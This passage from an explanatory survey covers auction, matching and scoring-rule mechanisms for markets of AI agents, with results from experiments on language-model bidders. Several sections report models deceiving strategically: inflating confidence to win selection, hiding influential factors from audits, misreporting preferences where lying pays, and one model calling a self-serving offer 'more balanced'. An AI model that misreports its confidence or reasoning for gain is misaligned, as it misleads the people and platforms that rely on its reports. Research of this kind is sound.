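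Bidding below your true value can't help in a second-price auction. A bidder that values the item at 30 and bids 25 pays no less when it wins, and if the best rival bid is 27, it loses the item, missing a profit of 3.

### Why a rising clock helps

In the clock auction, the price starts at zero and rises in steps of 0.50. At each price the model only chooses whether to stay or leave, and it isn't told when the others leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. Honest bidders therefore get the same result as in the sealed auction, to within one price step.

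Honesty is a dominant strategy in both auctions, but this is easier to recognise in the clock auction. The economist Shengwu Li formalised the difference in 2017. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, wherever an agent could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Suppose the price for task 1 in the running example falls from 10 until only one agent is left. A, whose cost is 2, is still in at a price of 5. Leaving now would earn it nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at 2 can't earn it less. A doesn't need to think about B or C to see that it should stay.

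With sealed bids, A does better to bid honestly and ask for 2 than to ask for 4, but to see this it has to compare the two bids separately for each combination of rival bids. Without that comparison, A might be tempted to ask for 4, because that bid could earn a large profit if the others ask for even more, while an honest bid could lose and earn nothing. Guo recommended obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for language models because they don't require this case-by-case comparison.

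The clock changes several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The models also didn't need to state the rule to follow it. When Claude's plan included the rule of staying while the price was below its value, its exits missed that value by 0.27 on average. When the plan didn't include this rule, they missed by 0.43 on average, which is still less than one price step.

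### Explanations that help and prompts that do harm

An allocator can't always change the procedure, so Zhu, Shah and Parkes also kept the sealed bid and changed only the text around it. One short addition, the safety description, included the words "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay". Another, the payoff tree, showed that a bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid if its bid is above the others, and loses and pays nothing if its bid is below them. It ended with the same point as the safety description.

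The next table gives the average distance between bid and value, whatever the direction, across the four older models.

| Addition to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| Safety description | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Everyone is rational, and everyone knows it | 3.16 | 2.13 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| What do the others think you will bid? | 3.16 | 3.87 |
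| What will the others bid? | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| You dislike risk | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The payoff tree and the safety description reduced the error for every model. Each improvement is statistically significant when tested alone, but falls just short of significance after correcting for all twenty prompts that the researchers tried.

Questions about rivals did harm, which is unsurprising. The best bid doesn't depend on what rivals do, and asking about them suggests that it does. Models told to dislike risk bid even lower, and Claude overbid by 8.4 on average when told to enjoy it, although an honest bid is best whatever a bidder's attitude to risk.

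Zhu, Shah and Parkes searched the models' plans for statements that might show an understanding of the rules, and found little connection between those statements and better bidding. Bids improved after the safety description, although none of 600 plans repeated its point and correct statements of the payment rule became no more common. The prompt about worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. These were keyword searches in plans of about 70 words, so they don't reveal what the models computed. But an allocator could easily be wrong if it judged an agent's understanding by its explanation.

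### A habit carried over from other auctions

When a plan named an amount, the model nearly always bid it, so the mistake behind these low bids was already in the plan. The most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which would be sensible in a first-price auction.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes also had GPT-4o bid under two other payment rules. Under one of them, the third-price rule, the winner pays the third-highest bid. In theory, the best bid differs greatly between the rules when there are three bidders and values are evenly spread.

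| Rule | Best bid, as a share of value | GPT-4o's average bid | Plans that intend to bid below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.67 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Second-price | 1.00 | 0.88 | 68% |
| Third-price | 2.00 | 0.88 | 60% |

GPT-4o bid below its value by roughly the same amount in all three auctions, which was too little in the first-price auction and too much in the other two. A bidder that lowered its bids to profit would have adjusted them to the payment rule, so GPT-4o's low bids in the second-price auction look like a habit. The effect of the safety description also suggests this, because explaining why honest bidding is profitable should help a confused bidder most.

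### Stronger models and one misleading description

In an appendix, Zhu, Shah and Parkes repeat the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These stronger models had an average error of 0.03 under the standard rules, which left almost nothing for the payoff tree or the safety description to correct. The underbidding and the benefits of both aids in the main experiment are findings about weaker models, and may not apply to a market built today with stronger ones.

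A formal argument that honesty is a dominant strategy appeared in 55% of GPT-5's plans and 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's. It appeared in no more than about 1% of any older model's plans.

But one change of wording undid this for Claude Sonnet 5. In the new description, the bidder's "price to win" is the highest bid made by any other player, and a bidder who bids more than this wins and pays that price. This is the second-price rule in different words, and it makes explicit that a bidder cannot influence the price it faces, which is what makes an auction truthful. Economists developed such descriptions to help people see that they should bid honestly.

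With this wording, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.7 because, in 145 plans, it correctly derived the best strategy for the wrong type of auction, a first-price one. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two thirds of one's value, so a bidder with a value of 30 would bid 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 0.12 to 2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

Claude Sonnet 5 misidentified the rules, and its skill at auction theory then made the error large and systematic. This differs from the problem Guo described, in which a model's valuation changes with its prompt, because here the value was printed in the prompt and stayed the same. An allocator could catch this error with little effort by having each model bid in test auctions with known values, using the exact wording of the real market, and repeating the test whenever the wording or the model changes.

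### People tend to bid too high

Human bidders also depart from honesty in second-price auctions, but they mostly bid too high rather than too low. In one of Li's experiments, about half the bids were honest and about 40% were too high. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with results from older laboratory experiments. Its human figures are rough because only averages and similar statistics were available from those experiments, so Shah and colleagues fitted a simple bidding model to them and used it to simulate human bids.

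GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small Llama-3-8B mostly bid below their values in second-price auctions, while GPT-5-mini bid its value. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too high, as people do. However, its average sealed bid in *Engineering Simplicity* was slightly too low, so even the direction of a model's errors may depend on the set-up.

The models resembled people more in which auctions produced larger errors. Shah and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of the average bid that theory recommends. By this measure, people miss by about 25% in first-price auctions and 6% in second-price ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did worse under the first-price rule, and clock auctions reduced the errors of every model with enough data. Llama-3-8B did worse under the second-price rule, and GPT-5-mini made too few errors for the two rules to be ranked. A designer could therefore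 use some of the weaker models to guess which of two auctions people will find easier, but not to predict how people will err.

In this study, merely describing a sealed second-price auction as a clock auction helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more truthfully. Zhu, Shah and Parkes found that a similar description made Gemma's bids more truthful and Gemini's less so, with no reliable effect overall.

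### Thirty exact bids against one

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports the sharpest contrast between models. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small Llama models in a sealed second-price auction, with 30 trials each. The bidder that valued the item most won every trial. When Llama 4 Scout held the top value of 90, it bid exactly 90 all 30 times. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

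Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the agents' behaviour. That is fair, but the inaccurate bids may have cost Llama 3.1 nothing. In their example, the other two bidders value the item at 40 and 65. If both are honest, any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65, so a bid of 75 earns as much as a bid of 90. Bidding 75 would have been a real mistake against a rival who valued the item at 80. Counting exact matches treats both cases alike and doesn't measure how much money a model gives up.

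Their first run had also made Llama 4 Scout look less honest than it was, because the program that read the answers took the first number in each response as the bid, and the model often numbered the steps of its reasoning. Similarly, Zhu, Shah and Parkes report that an early version of their analysis attached clock exits to the wrong bidders, which made the stronger models' errors look about ten times larger. When errors are as small as 0.03, apparent dishonesty may be due more to the software that reads the bids than to the model.

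### Do models misreport when it pays?

A model that bids honestly under a truthful rule may report its true value whatever the rules are, or it may have calculated that honesty is the most profitable choice. Only testing it under a rule that rewards lying can distinguish these explanations.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* makes this comparison in a setting without money. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for five applicants who ranked five places, such as jobs or schools. Every applicant knew everyone else's preferences, which makes a profitable lie easier to find. The prompt gave the model a "True Preference List", told it to get a place as high on that list as possible, and asked for a ranking to submit. They tested five mechanisms and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, scenario and set of preferences.

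The Boston mechanism rewards lying because each place it gives out is final. Suppose an applicant prefers X, then Y, then Z, but X prefers somebody else. If the applicant ranks X first, X rejects it, and by then Y may have gone to someone who ranked Y first, leaving the applicant with Z. The applicant could have got Y by falsely ranking it first.

Deferred acceptance removes this motive. Each place holds its best applicant only provisionally, and drops that applicant if a better one arrives later. An honest applicant who is rejected by X can therefore still displace a lower-ranked applicant at Y. Random serial dictatorship, in which applicants take turns choosing in a random order, is also truthful.

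The models submitted honest rankings close to 100% of the time under both truthful rules. They did so far less often under the Boston mechanism, where many of the false rankings got them better places. So these models don't automatically report honestly. They submitted rankings that contradicted the list labelled as true, mainly where this could help them.

The other two mechanisms fit this explanation less well. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) reruns the procedure after removing applications that block others without helping the applicant. Under EADA, an applicant can occasionally gain by lying. With two sets of preferences where this was possible, the models were honest 87% of the time, compared with 95% under ordinary deferred acceptance. The lies often backfired. Under top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, lying never helps the applicant.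 Yet Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under EADA.

Both procedures are complicated, so some of the false rankings may have been strategic attempts that went wrong. GPT-5.2 also ran with its extended reasoning switched off. Its rankings were less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same.

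Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino suggest that markets of AI agents may need stricter guarantees of truthfulness than markets of people, because the agents are better at finding weaknesses. The Boston results support this, but the EADA results don't. In a comparable experiment with the same preferences, people were honest about 70% of the time under EADA and 55% under deferred acceptance, so the models were more honest than people under both.

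Some of this honesty may also come from memory. The prompts didn't name the mechanisms or mention dominant strategies, but the models sometimes did in their reasoning. Economists have written about deferred acceptance for decades, so a model can recognise it and recall the standard advice. It would have no such advice to recall for a new task-assignment rule.

By contrast, the weaker models in *Engineering Simplicity* misreported even under deferred acceptance, putting 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. This rate fell to 0.2% when the prompt explained that a rejection only moves an applicant on to its next choice, and rose to 7.8% when the prompt asked the model to think one rejection ahead. These misreports are best understood as mistakes, because they gained the models nothing and nearly vanished after a short explanation.

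### What sellers do when they know the buyers' values

Auctions with money give similar evidence of strategy. In Dube's first-price auctions, most models bid exactly half the stated value, which was the most profitable bid. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in which both buyers and sellers can misreport. They had ten recent models trade in double auctions, each with three buyers and three sellers. Buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices, all at the same time and only once. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price.

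The midpoint rule rewards shading, as it did for Chatterjee and Samuelson's buyer and seller, and an agent that knows the other side's value or cost can see how far it could shade its bid. Suppose a seller has a cost of 4 and the buyer paired with it has a value of 10. If the seller asks for 8 and the buyer bids 10, they trade at 9 instead of the 7 they would have agreed on if both had been honest. But if the buyer shades too and bids 6, they don't trade, and each misses the profit of 3 it would have made if both had been honest.

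Erdogan and colleagues varied only what the agents knew about each other. In one condition, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, called full disclosure, they also knew the exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that the agents achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
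| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

With full disclosure, sellers on all ten models set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The instructions to maximise gains were the same in both conditions, so a fixed habit like GPT-4o's can't explain the change. The agents used what they had learned about the other side to seek better prices.

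The bids still contained good information about who should trade. If every profitable pair formed by the auction had gone ahead, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would each have achieved over 99% of the possible gains. The agents exaggerated the amounts, but the order of their bids largely matched the order of their true values. The problem was the prices, mostly in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin. In those markets, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades under full disclosure. When margins were narrow, full disclosure helped several models trade more.

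These failures can happen even when both agents reason well. If the seller's cost of 4 and the buyer's value of 10 are both known, any price between them is an equilibrium, because whether one side names 5 or 9, the other does best to name the same number. But the agents have only one attempt and can't agree on a price beforehand, so both can misreport sensibly and still lose the trade. Pairing different models didn't solve the problem. Full disclosure lowered the gains in all six combinations that Erdogan and colleagues tried, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

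In the same study, some models also negotiated in free text, where misleading claims are easier to spot. GPT-5.1 called one counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. In another case, it claimed, until Gemini challenged it, that no beneficial trade existed. These examples come from single conversations, and a false claim may be a miscalculation. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, tried to accept deals that would have left it worse off in 8.9% of the bargaining sessions in which it knew nothing about the other side. Since the same transcripts can contain both shrewd demands and blunders, a single false statement is poor evidence of intent. A pattern of false statements is better evidence, especially if the statements change when the reward for making them changes.

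### Nobody has tested a full VCG assignment

All the auctions in which these models bid honestly had one item and one private number per bidder. No published experiment appears to have given current language models a separate cost for each of several tasks and assigned the tasks with VCG payments. Albayaydh and Zhao call their auction VCG-style, but with one item it is a second-price auction. They also had three agents try to divide five jobs, but by negotiation without payments, and all three had to agree on exactly the same plan within six rounds. The agents succeeded once in 24 attempts, which is better evidence about that protocol and an 8-billion-parameter model than about honesty.

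*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Six agents, running on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compete for ranked positions under payments designed to keep them truthful. In the main set-up, however, a program calculates the expected utility of every possible report, so the results test the payment rule more than the models' judgement. In one further experiment, the models report without the calculator.

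VCG may pose new difficulties because an agent must account for how two or more reports together affect which task it gets, and for how its payment depends on what the work would have cost without it. A clock auction for one item avoids this reasoning, but an equally simple procedure may not exist for every assignment problem. For deferred acceptance, one exists only when the places' priorities follow certain patterns. Even then, it doesn't guarantee correct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku made errors in 16 of 194 decisions in such a step-by-step version of deferred acceptance.

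If A, B and C in the running example all add a 20% profit margin to their costs, the cheapest assignment stays the same, but the allocator pays 13.2 instead of 11. If only A adds a margin, the assignment stays the same until the margin exceeds a third, when A loses task 2 to C and the true cost of the work rises from 8 to 9. Agents running on the same model may therefore overcharge the allocator without raising the true cost, while a market that mixes models that add a margin with models that don't can give tasks to the wrong agents.

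## How can an agent be paid to be honest about its chance of success?

Unlike the agents in the running example, real agents sometimes fail to complete their tasks. A cheap agent that fails half the time may be a worse choice than an expensive one that never does. The allocator therefore needs a second private number from each agent, its chance of success, and VCG payments don't ensure that agents report it truthfully.

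Suppose only task 1 is on offer and a completed task is worth 20 to the allocator. An agent bears its cost whether or not it succeeds.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| B | 3 | 90% | 18 − 3 = 15 |
| C | 6 | 100% | 20 − 6 = 14 |

B should get the task. VCG pays the winner its expected value to the allocator, minus the best that the allocator could have achieved without it. An honest B receives 18 − 14 = 4, a profit of 1. But if A claims to be certain of success, it appears to add 20 − 2 = 18, so it wins and receives 20 − 15 = 5, a profit of 3. The allocator then pays 5 for work worth 10 on average, instead of 4 for work worth 18.

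The proof that VCG is truthful assumes that an outcome's value to everyone else depends only on the assignment. Here the allocator's value also depends on the winner's actual reliability, but the payment is based on the reliability the winner reports.

### Contracts that pay for results

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, base the winner's payment on the actual result instead of the claimed chance of success. Let h be the highest expected value minus cost among the other agents' reports. The winner receives 20 − h if it completes the task and pays h if it fails.

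For B, h is 14, so it receives 6 for a success and pays 14 for a failure. That averages 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14 = 4, the same as before. If A wins by claiming certainty, h is 15. A then receives 5 half the time and pays 15 the other half, and after its cost of 2 it loses 7 on average. In general,

winner's average profit = 20 × (true chance of success) − (true cost) − h.

An agent profits from winning only if its true contribution exceeds h, and an honest report wins in exactly those cases. This is true whatever the other agents report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

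The drawback is that B takes on risk, with a 90% chance of making a profit of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 17. Porter and colleagues point out that the allocator could cover such losses with a lump sum, but the expense would be unacceptable.

The method extends to several tasks if the allocator values each one separately. If tasks are valuable only together, the payments can exceed what the work is worth. Suppose a project worth 3 needs two tasks, and two agents can each do a different one, at no cost and without fail. The project is worth nothing if either agent is missing, so each receives 3 and the allocator pays 6. Porter and colleagues prove that with such combined values, no dominant-strategy mechanism can always choose the best assignment, satisfy individual rationality and keep the allocator from losing money on average.

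Another problem arises when one task can't start until another is finished. Suppose a delivery worth 20 can go by a direct route that works 10% of the time, or in two legs that each work half the time. Every attempt costs 1. One agent owns the direct route and the first leg, and another owns the second leg. If both are honest, the allocator chooses the two legs, and the second agent receives 18 if the delivery arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't. It earns 2.5 on average after costs. But if the first agent is lying and its leg never works, the second agent pays 2 every time without ever attempting its own leg. It would do better to claim that its own leg never works either. So honesty is an agent's best strategy only if the others are honest, which is the same weaker guarantee that M-DPOP offers.

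If the allocator can verify costs after the work, it can reduce both the risk and the overpayment by reimbursing each agent's actual cost and adding a small share of the net value (realised value minus all costs). With a share of 1%, B receives 3.17 if it completes task 1 and 2.97 if it fails, so it can lose only 0.03. But the incentive to be honest shrinks as well. If A lied to get the task, its average bonus would fall from 0.15 to 0.08, so A would gain from lying if getting the work brought it an outside benefit of more than 0.07.

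All these contracts also assume that participants are risk-neutral. In *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) prove that the contracts keep each agent honest when the others are honest if and only if each participant's value changes linearly with each agent's chance of success. A client who considers a service worthless below 99% reliability violates this condition.

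### Agents that report on each other

An agent may not be the best judge of its own reliability. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a rendering company that believes its images are good enough for a feature film, while the film studio disagrees. The allocator could ask every agent to rate every other agent's chance of success and combine the ratings. But if it puts the combined ratings into the contract above, agents gain by rating their rivals too low.

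Suppose a task is worth 1 and costs nothing to do. Agent F puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and agent G's at 1.0. G puts its own chance at 0.6 and F's at 0.8. The averages are 0.7 for F and 0.8 for G, so G should win. If F rates G at 0, G's average drops to 0.3 and F wins. The allocator ignores F's ratings when it calculates F's payment, so the benchmark is G's rating of itself, 0.6. F then earns 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average, whereas it would have earned nothing if G had won.

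Ramchurn and colleagues remove this motive by giving the losers the same stake in the result as the winner. If all ratings lie between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the allocator can give each of two agents 0.4 when the task succeeds and charge each of them 0.6 when it fails, whichever agent does it. Both then earn more on average if the more reliable agent gets the task. With a success rate of 80%, each earns 0.2 on average, and the allocator keeps 0.4 of the task's average value of 0.8.

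This can become expensive. If ratings could be as low as 0.3, the charge for failure would have to drop to 0.3 for every honest agent to be willing to take part, and the reward for success would rise to 0.7. The allocator would then pay the two agents a total of 1 on average for a task worth 0.8. Losing bidders must also agree to pay when somebody else fails.

The calculation is also harder. In 2009, the researchers' program could solve problems with 50 agents and 6 tasks within a minute, but needed hours for 70 agents and 8 tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the straight-line condition also applies here, so the combined rating must change in proportion to each individual rating, as a weighted average does.

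### Failing on purpose and finishing late

An agent can also decide not to try. Zhang and de Weerdt's *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures* gives an example in which a client has a goal worth 10 and spends 8 on the first step. The client needs another agent to do the second step, at a cost to that agent of 1. VCG pays the agent 2 in advance, so it earns 1 if it does the work and 2 if it doesn't.

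Paying for results solves this simple case. Under the contract for task 1, B would save 3 by not trying, but it would then have to pay 14. Porter and colleagues say that many of their results also hold when agents can fail deliberately. They exclude their result for tasks that depend on each other, because an agent that fails early may avoid the cost of its later tasks. Zhang and de Weerdt prove that when tasks have such dependencies and agents may refuse to work, no efficient mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy.

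Zhang and de Weerdt propose making an agent that fails pay a fine at least as large as the most it could have gained, and compensating the others so that no honest agent loses money. Each agent then does best by being honest if the others are honest too. But the rule treats every failure as deliberate, and they see no direct way to combine it with a rule for accidents, because the allocator can't tell deliberate failures from accidental ones. This matters for language models because two of those that Fradkin and Krishnan tested each failed about a fifth of their tasks, and fines that large would drive away honest agents.

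An agent can gain by exaggerating its speed, just as it can by exaggerating its chance of success. Varakantham and Fu, in *Mechanism Design for Strategic Project Scheduling*, consider large events such as a Formula 1 race, where contractors report how long their tasks will take and the organiser values an early finish. Suppose a one-task project is worth 20 minus the number of days it takes, the work costs nothing, and the runner-up offers to finish in 5 days, which would be worth 15. If a contractor that needs 8 days claims 2, VCG pays it the project's value at the claimed time minus the runner-up's value, or 18 − 15 = 3. If the payment uses the actual time instead, it is 12 − 15 = −3, so the contractor loses 3.

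Varakantham and Fu give two versions for projects with many tasks. The first bases payments on every agent's actual times, so nobody can be paid until the whole project is finished, and honesty is best only if the others are honest. The second uses the agent's own actual time and the times the others reported, which makes honesty a dominant strategy and allows each agent to be paid as soon as its own work is done. Their argument that the organiser never loses money seems to overlook agents that nobody can replace. In the project worth 3 that needs both agents, their formula also pays each agent 3.

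### Paying for the forecast itself

Sometimes an allocator wants the probability itself, for example to decide whether a result needs checking. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a forecast that is highest on average when the forecaster states its real belief. The Brier score, in the form that pays up to 1, is

score = 1 − (report − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent believes its chance is q and reports r, its average score is

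1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. An agent that believes its chance is 0.5 earns 0.75 on average if it reports honestly and 0.71 if it reports 0.7. The square is essential because if the payment were 1 minus the unsquared distance between report and outcome, an agent that believes its chance is 0.6 would earn the most on average by reporting 1.

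*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that there are many other proper scoring rules, roughly one for every strictly convex function. They all reward an agent for honestly reporting what it believes, but they differ in how much they reward the effort of forming a better belief. The choice of rule therefore matters when an allocator wants agents to run a test before they state their chances.

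### When the forecast decides who gets the work

The guarantee assumes that the agent gains nothing from its forecast except the score. In task assignment, a higher forecast can also win the work. Let b be the benefit of selection, η the weight on the score, and d the amount by which an agent must exaggerate to be selected. The exaggeration costs η·d² on average, so it pays whenever

b > η·d².

With b = 0.1, η = 1 and d = 0.2, the agent gains 0.1 and loses 0.04. A larger η deters more agents but never all of them, because an agent just below the cutoff can get the full benefit with a small lie, for which the penalty is tiny. To deter an agent that is only 0.01 below the cutoff, η would have to be at least 1,000.

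*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a related problem. If a decision maker asks for forecasts about several options and always takes the one that looks best, nobody observes how the others would have turned out, and scoring rules can't always keep the forecaster honest. Giving every option some chance of being chosen restores honesty, but the decision maker then sometimes takes an option that looks worse.

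In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) still has the decision-maker choose the option that looks best, but changes the payment. In his example, a mayor moves a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster gets a kickback from the hall. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, so that the forecaster is left with only the score. In the numerical example above, the allocator would deduct 0.1 from the selected agent's pay, and an agent that exaggerated by 0.2 would lose 0.04.

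This requires the allocator to know the benefit. If it deducts 0.01 too little, the agent still gains by exaggerating its chance of success by up to 0.1. Boutilier derives limits on how far an expert will misreport when the decision maker knows the expert's interests only roughly. He also shows that the score needs to be steep mainly for forecasts near the point where the decision changes.

### Audited Pivot Scoring

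The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM), which *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* introduced in October 2026, combines Boutilier's payment with a VCG payment. Several agents have each produced something, such as a set of documents, and report how likely it is to be useful. The platform gives a few places to the agents with the highest reports. Each agent then receives

transfer = −(selection benefit) − (pivot charge) + (audit factor) × (x × outcome + η × score).

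- The first term cancels what the agent gains from selection, as in Boutilier's rule.
- The pivot charge is the Clarke charge, the reported value that the other agents lose because this one takes a place.
- x is the public value of the agent's place, or zero if it has none. Multiplied by the outcome, it credits the agent with the value that its work turned out to have.
- The score is the Brier score, with weight η.
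- The audit factor is 1/ε if the platform checks the agent's work and zero otherwise, where ε is the probability of a check.

The audit factor lets the platform check only some of the work. If ε is 0.3, the agent receives the last part of the payment in 30% of cases, multiplied by 3.33, so the average stays the same. The platform must also audit agents it didn't select, and the report must not affect the chance of an audit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this second condition with models that report how much various factors influenced an answer. When reporting more influence made an audit more likely and a table showed what each report would earn, the models overwhelmingly hid the factors. They overwhelmingly told the truth when the chance of an audit didn't depend on the report.

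Suppose A and B compete for one place with x = 1. A believes its chance of success is 0.5, and B reports 0.6. Being selected brings a benefit of 0.1, and η is 1. These are A's average earnings, including that benefit.

| Payment rule | A reports 0.5 and loses | A reports 0.7 and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Score minus selection benefit | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| APSM | 0.75 | 0.61 |

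Under APSM, A pays a pivot charge of 0.6 for a place where its work is worth only 0.5 on average. This part of the payment is the same as Porter and colleagues' contract, so A gains 0.4 if it succeeds and loses 0.6 if it fails.

The truthfulness proof follows the one for VCG. Once the selection benefit has cancelled, an agent's average utility is

(total value of the assignment, with the agent's own chance at its true belief) − constant + η × (average score).

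As before, an honest report makes the first part as large as possible, and it also gives the highest average score. A lie of size d therefore costs the agent at least η·d² on average. Without the score, honesty would still be a best strategy, but not the only one. In one of the paper's simulated cases, an agent that believed its chance was 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 and earned the same.

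Boutilier's rule already makes honesty the unique best report, so the pivot charge adds nothing for an agent that calculates perfectly and is meant for agents that make mistakes. If A is 0.01 below the cutoff, the smallest lie that wins the place costs it about 0.0001 under Boutilier's rule and about 0.01 under APSM, so under APSM a slight miscalculation is less likely to change who gets the place.

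### What the models did

The main tests used 200 web searches, with six agents competing for two places. The researchers first fixed each agent's documents and initial confidence, then asked the model for a final confidence under different payment rules.

Without a calculator, agents stated confidence 0.218 higher when offered a reward for being selected than when neutrally asked to state it again. Among agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% raised it past the cutoff when offered the reward, while none did after the neutral request. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The agents had the same evidence and only the reward changed, so poor self-knowledge can't explain the difference.

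The 51.6% figure is weaker evidence about scoring rules in general. Selection was worth 1 in these tests and η was also 1, so an agent could never lose as much from the score as it would gain from being selected. A heavier score would probably have deterred more agents, though the threshold result means some would still have had a reason to exaggerate.

In the second test, a tool told each model what every permitted report would earn on average, and the model chose its own report.

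| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same assignment as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Score minus selection benefit | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| APSM | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The calculator made the models more honest only under rules that rewarded honesty. Under the score alone, more of them crossed the cutoff with the calculator than without it. Both compensated rules nearly removed the distortion. The simpler one produced the right assignment more often, and the models more often picked a report that earned the most under it, 93.7% of the time compared with 86.7% under the other rule.

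This counts against APSM, whose main claimed advantage is that it tolerates mistakes. APSM did better in simulations where a program chose the reports and the researchers added random errors to its calculations. The assignment changed in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.6% under the simpler rule. To match APSM, the simpler rule had to weight the score about eight times as heavily, which also makes payments far more variable. But the errors that real models made with the calculator were evidently not random in this way.

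The researchers didn't test either compensated rule without the calculator, so nobody knows whether models would be honest after reading only a description of the rule. They may not be, because in the study of audit rules, models chose the truthful report much less often when they had only a description of the audit policy and no table of earnings.

In a further simulation, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and a program chose their reports. The platform found the cause in 90.7% of cases under APSM, compared with 62.7% under the score alone. The simpler compensated rule did as well as APSM because the program made no mistakes.

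Honest reports don't guarantee a good assignment, either. When the agents in the web searches first discussed their confidence with each other, their probabilities became much more accurate overall, but the quality of the search results fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1. The discussion had also made it harder to tell which agent's documents were best.

### Unknown benefits, rare audits and later rounds

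Both compensated rules depend heavily on the platform knowing what selection is worth. When the platform's figure was wrong by 5%, the share of correct assignments in the simulation fell from 100% to 46.5% under APSM and to about 15% under the simpler rule. The size of the error that becomes profitable helps explain this, since an uncancelled benefit of 0.05 rewards an exaggeration of up to 0.22 under the simpler rule. In a real market, selection may bring a supplier new customers, data or a better reputation, and no platform could price these to within 5%.

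Rare audits save work but make payments erratic. With a 10% chance of an audit, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web searches and 30 times as high in the database test. The platform audited nobody in more than half the rounds. The proof covers only agents that care solely about average earnings, so an owner who dislikes risk might misreport or choose not to take part.

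Audits are also harder when agents report before they work. In these tests, the documents and diagnoses already existed, so the platform could check any of them. To audit an agent that didn't get a task, an allocator would have to pay it to do the task anyway. Porter and colleagues' contract requires only the winner's result, so it is more practical for assigning new work, as long as agents can bear the losses.

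APSM also doesn't account for collusion or limits on the platform's budget, and it assumes that agents care only about the current round. But an agent that expects more work has reason to care about its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who repeatedly decides whether to delegate a task and learns about the agent's honesty and ability from the results. The agent can hide its weaknesses by stating a confidence so low that the user does the task herself and never sees the agent's result. In the experiments, however, the language model greatly overstated its confidence in nearly every situation. Under the paper's model of delegation, a user who faces only strategic agents shouldn't delegate unless more than 64% of them are able to do the work.

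## Do agents know and state their own abilities when they compete for work?

Even under a truthful mechanism, an agent that misjudges its own ability can win work that should go to another agent. Suppose A, B and C again bid for task 1, worth 20 if completed, under Porter and colleagues' contract. A succeeds half the time but believes it never fails. It takes the task from the more reliable B, just as it would by lying, and the expected value of the work minus its cost drops from 15 to 8. A's owner bears the loss because A has to pay the allocator after every failure.

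### What six models predicted

Fradkin and Krishnan start from a simpler contract, which pays an agent its bid only if it completes the task. An agent with cost c and chance of success p breaks even on average if it bids

bid = c / p.

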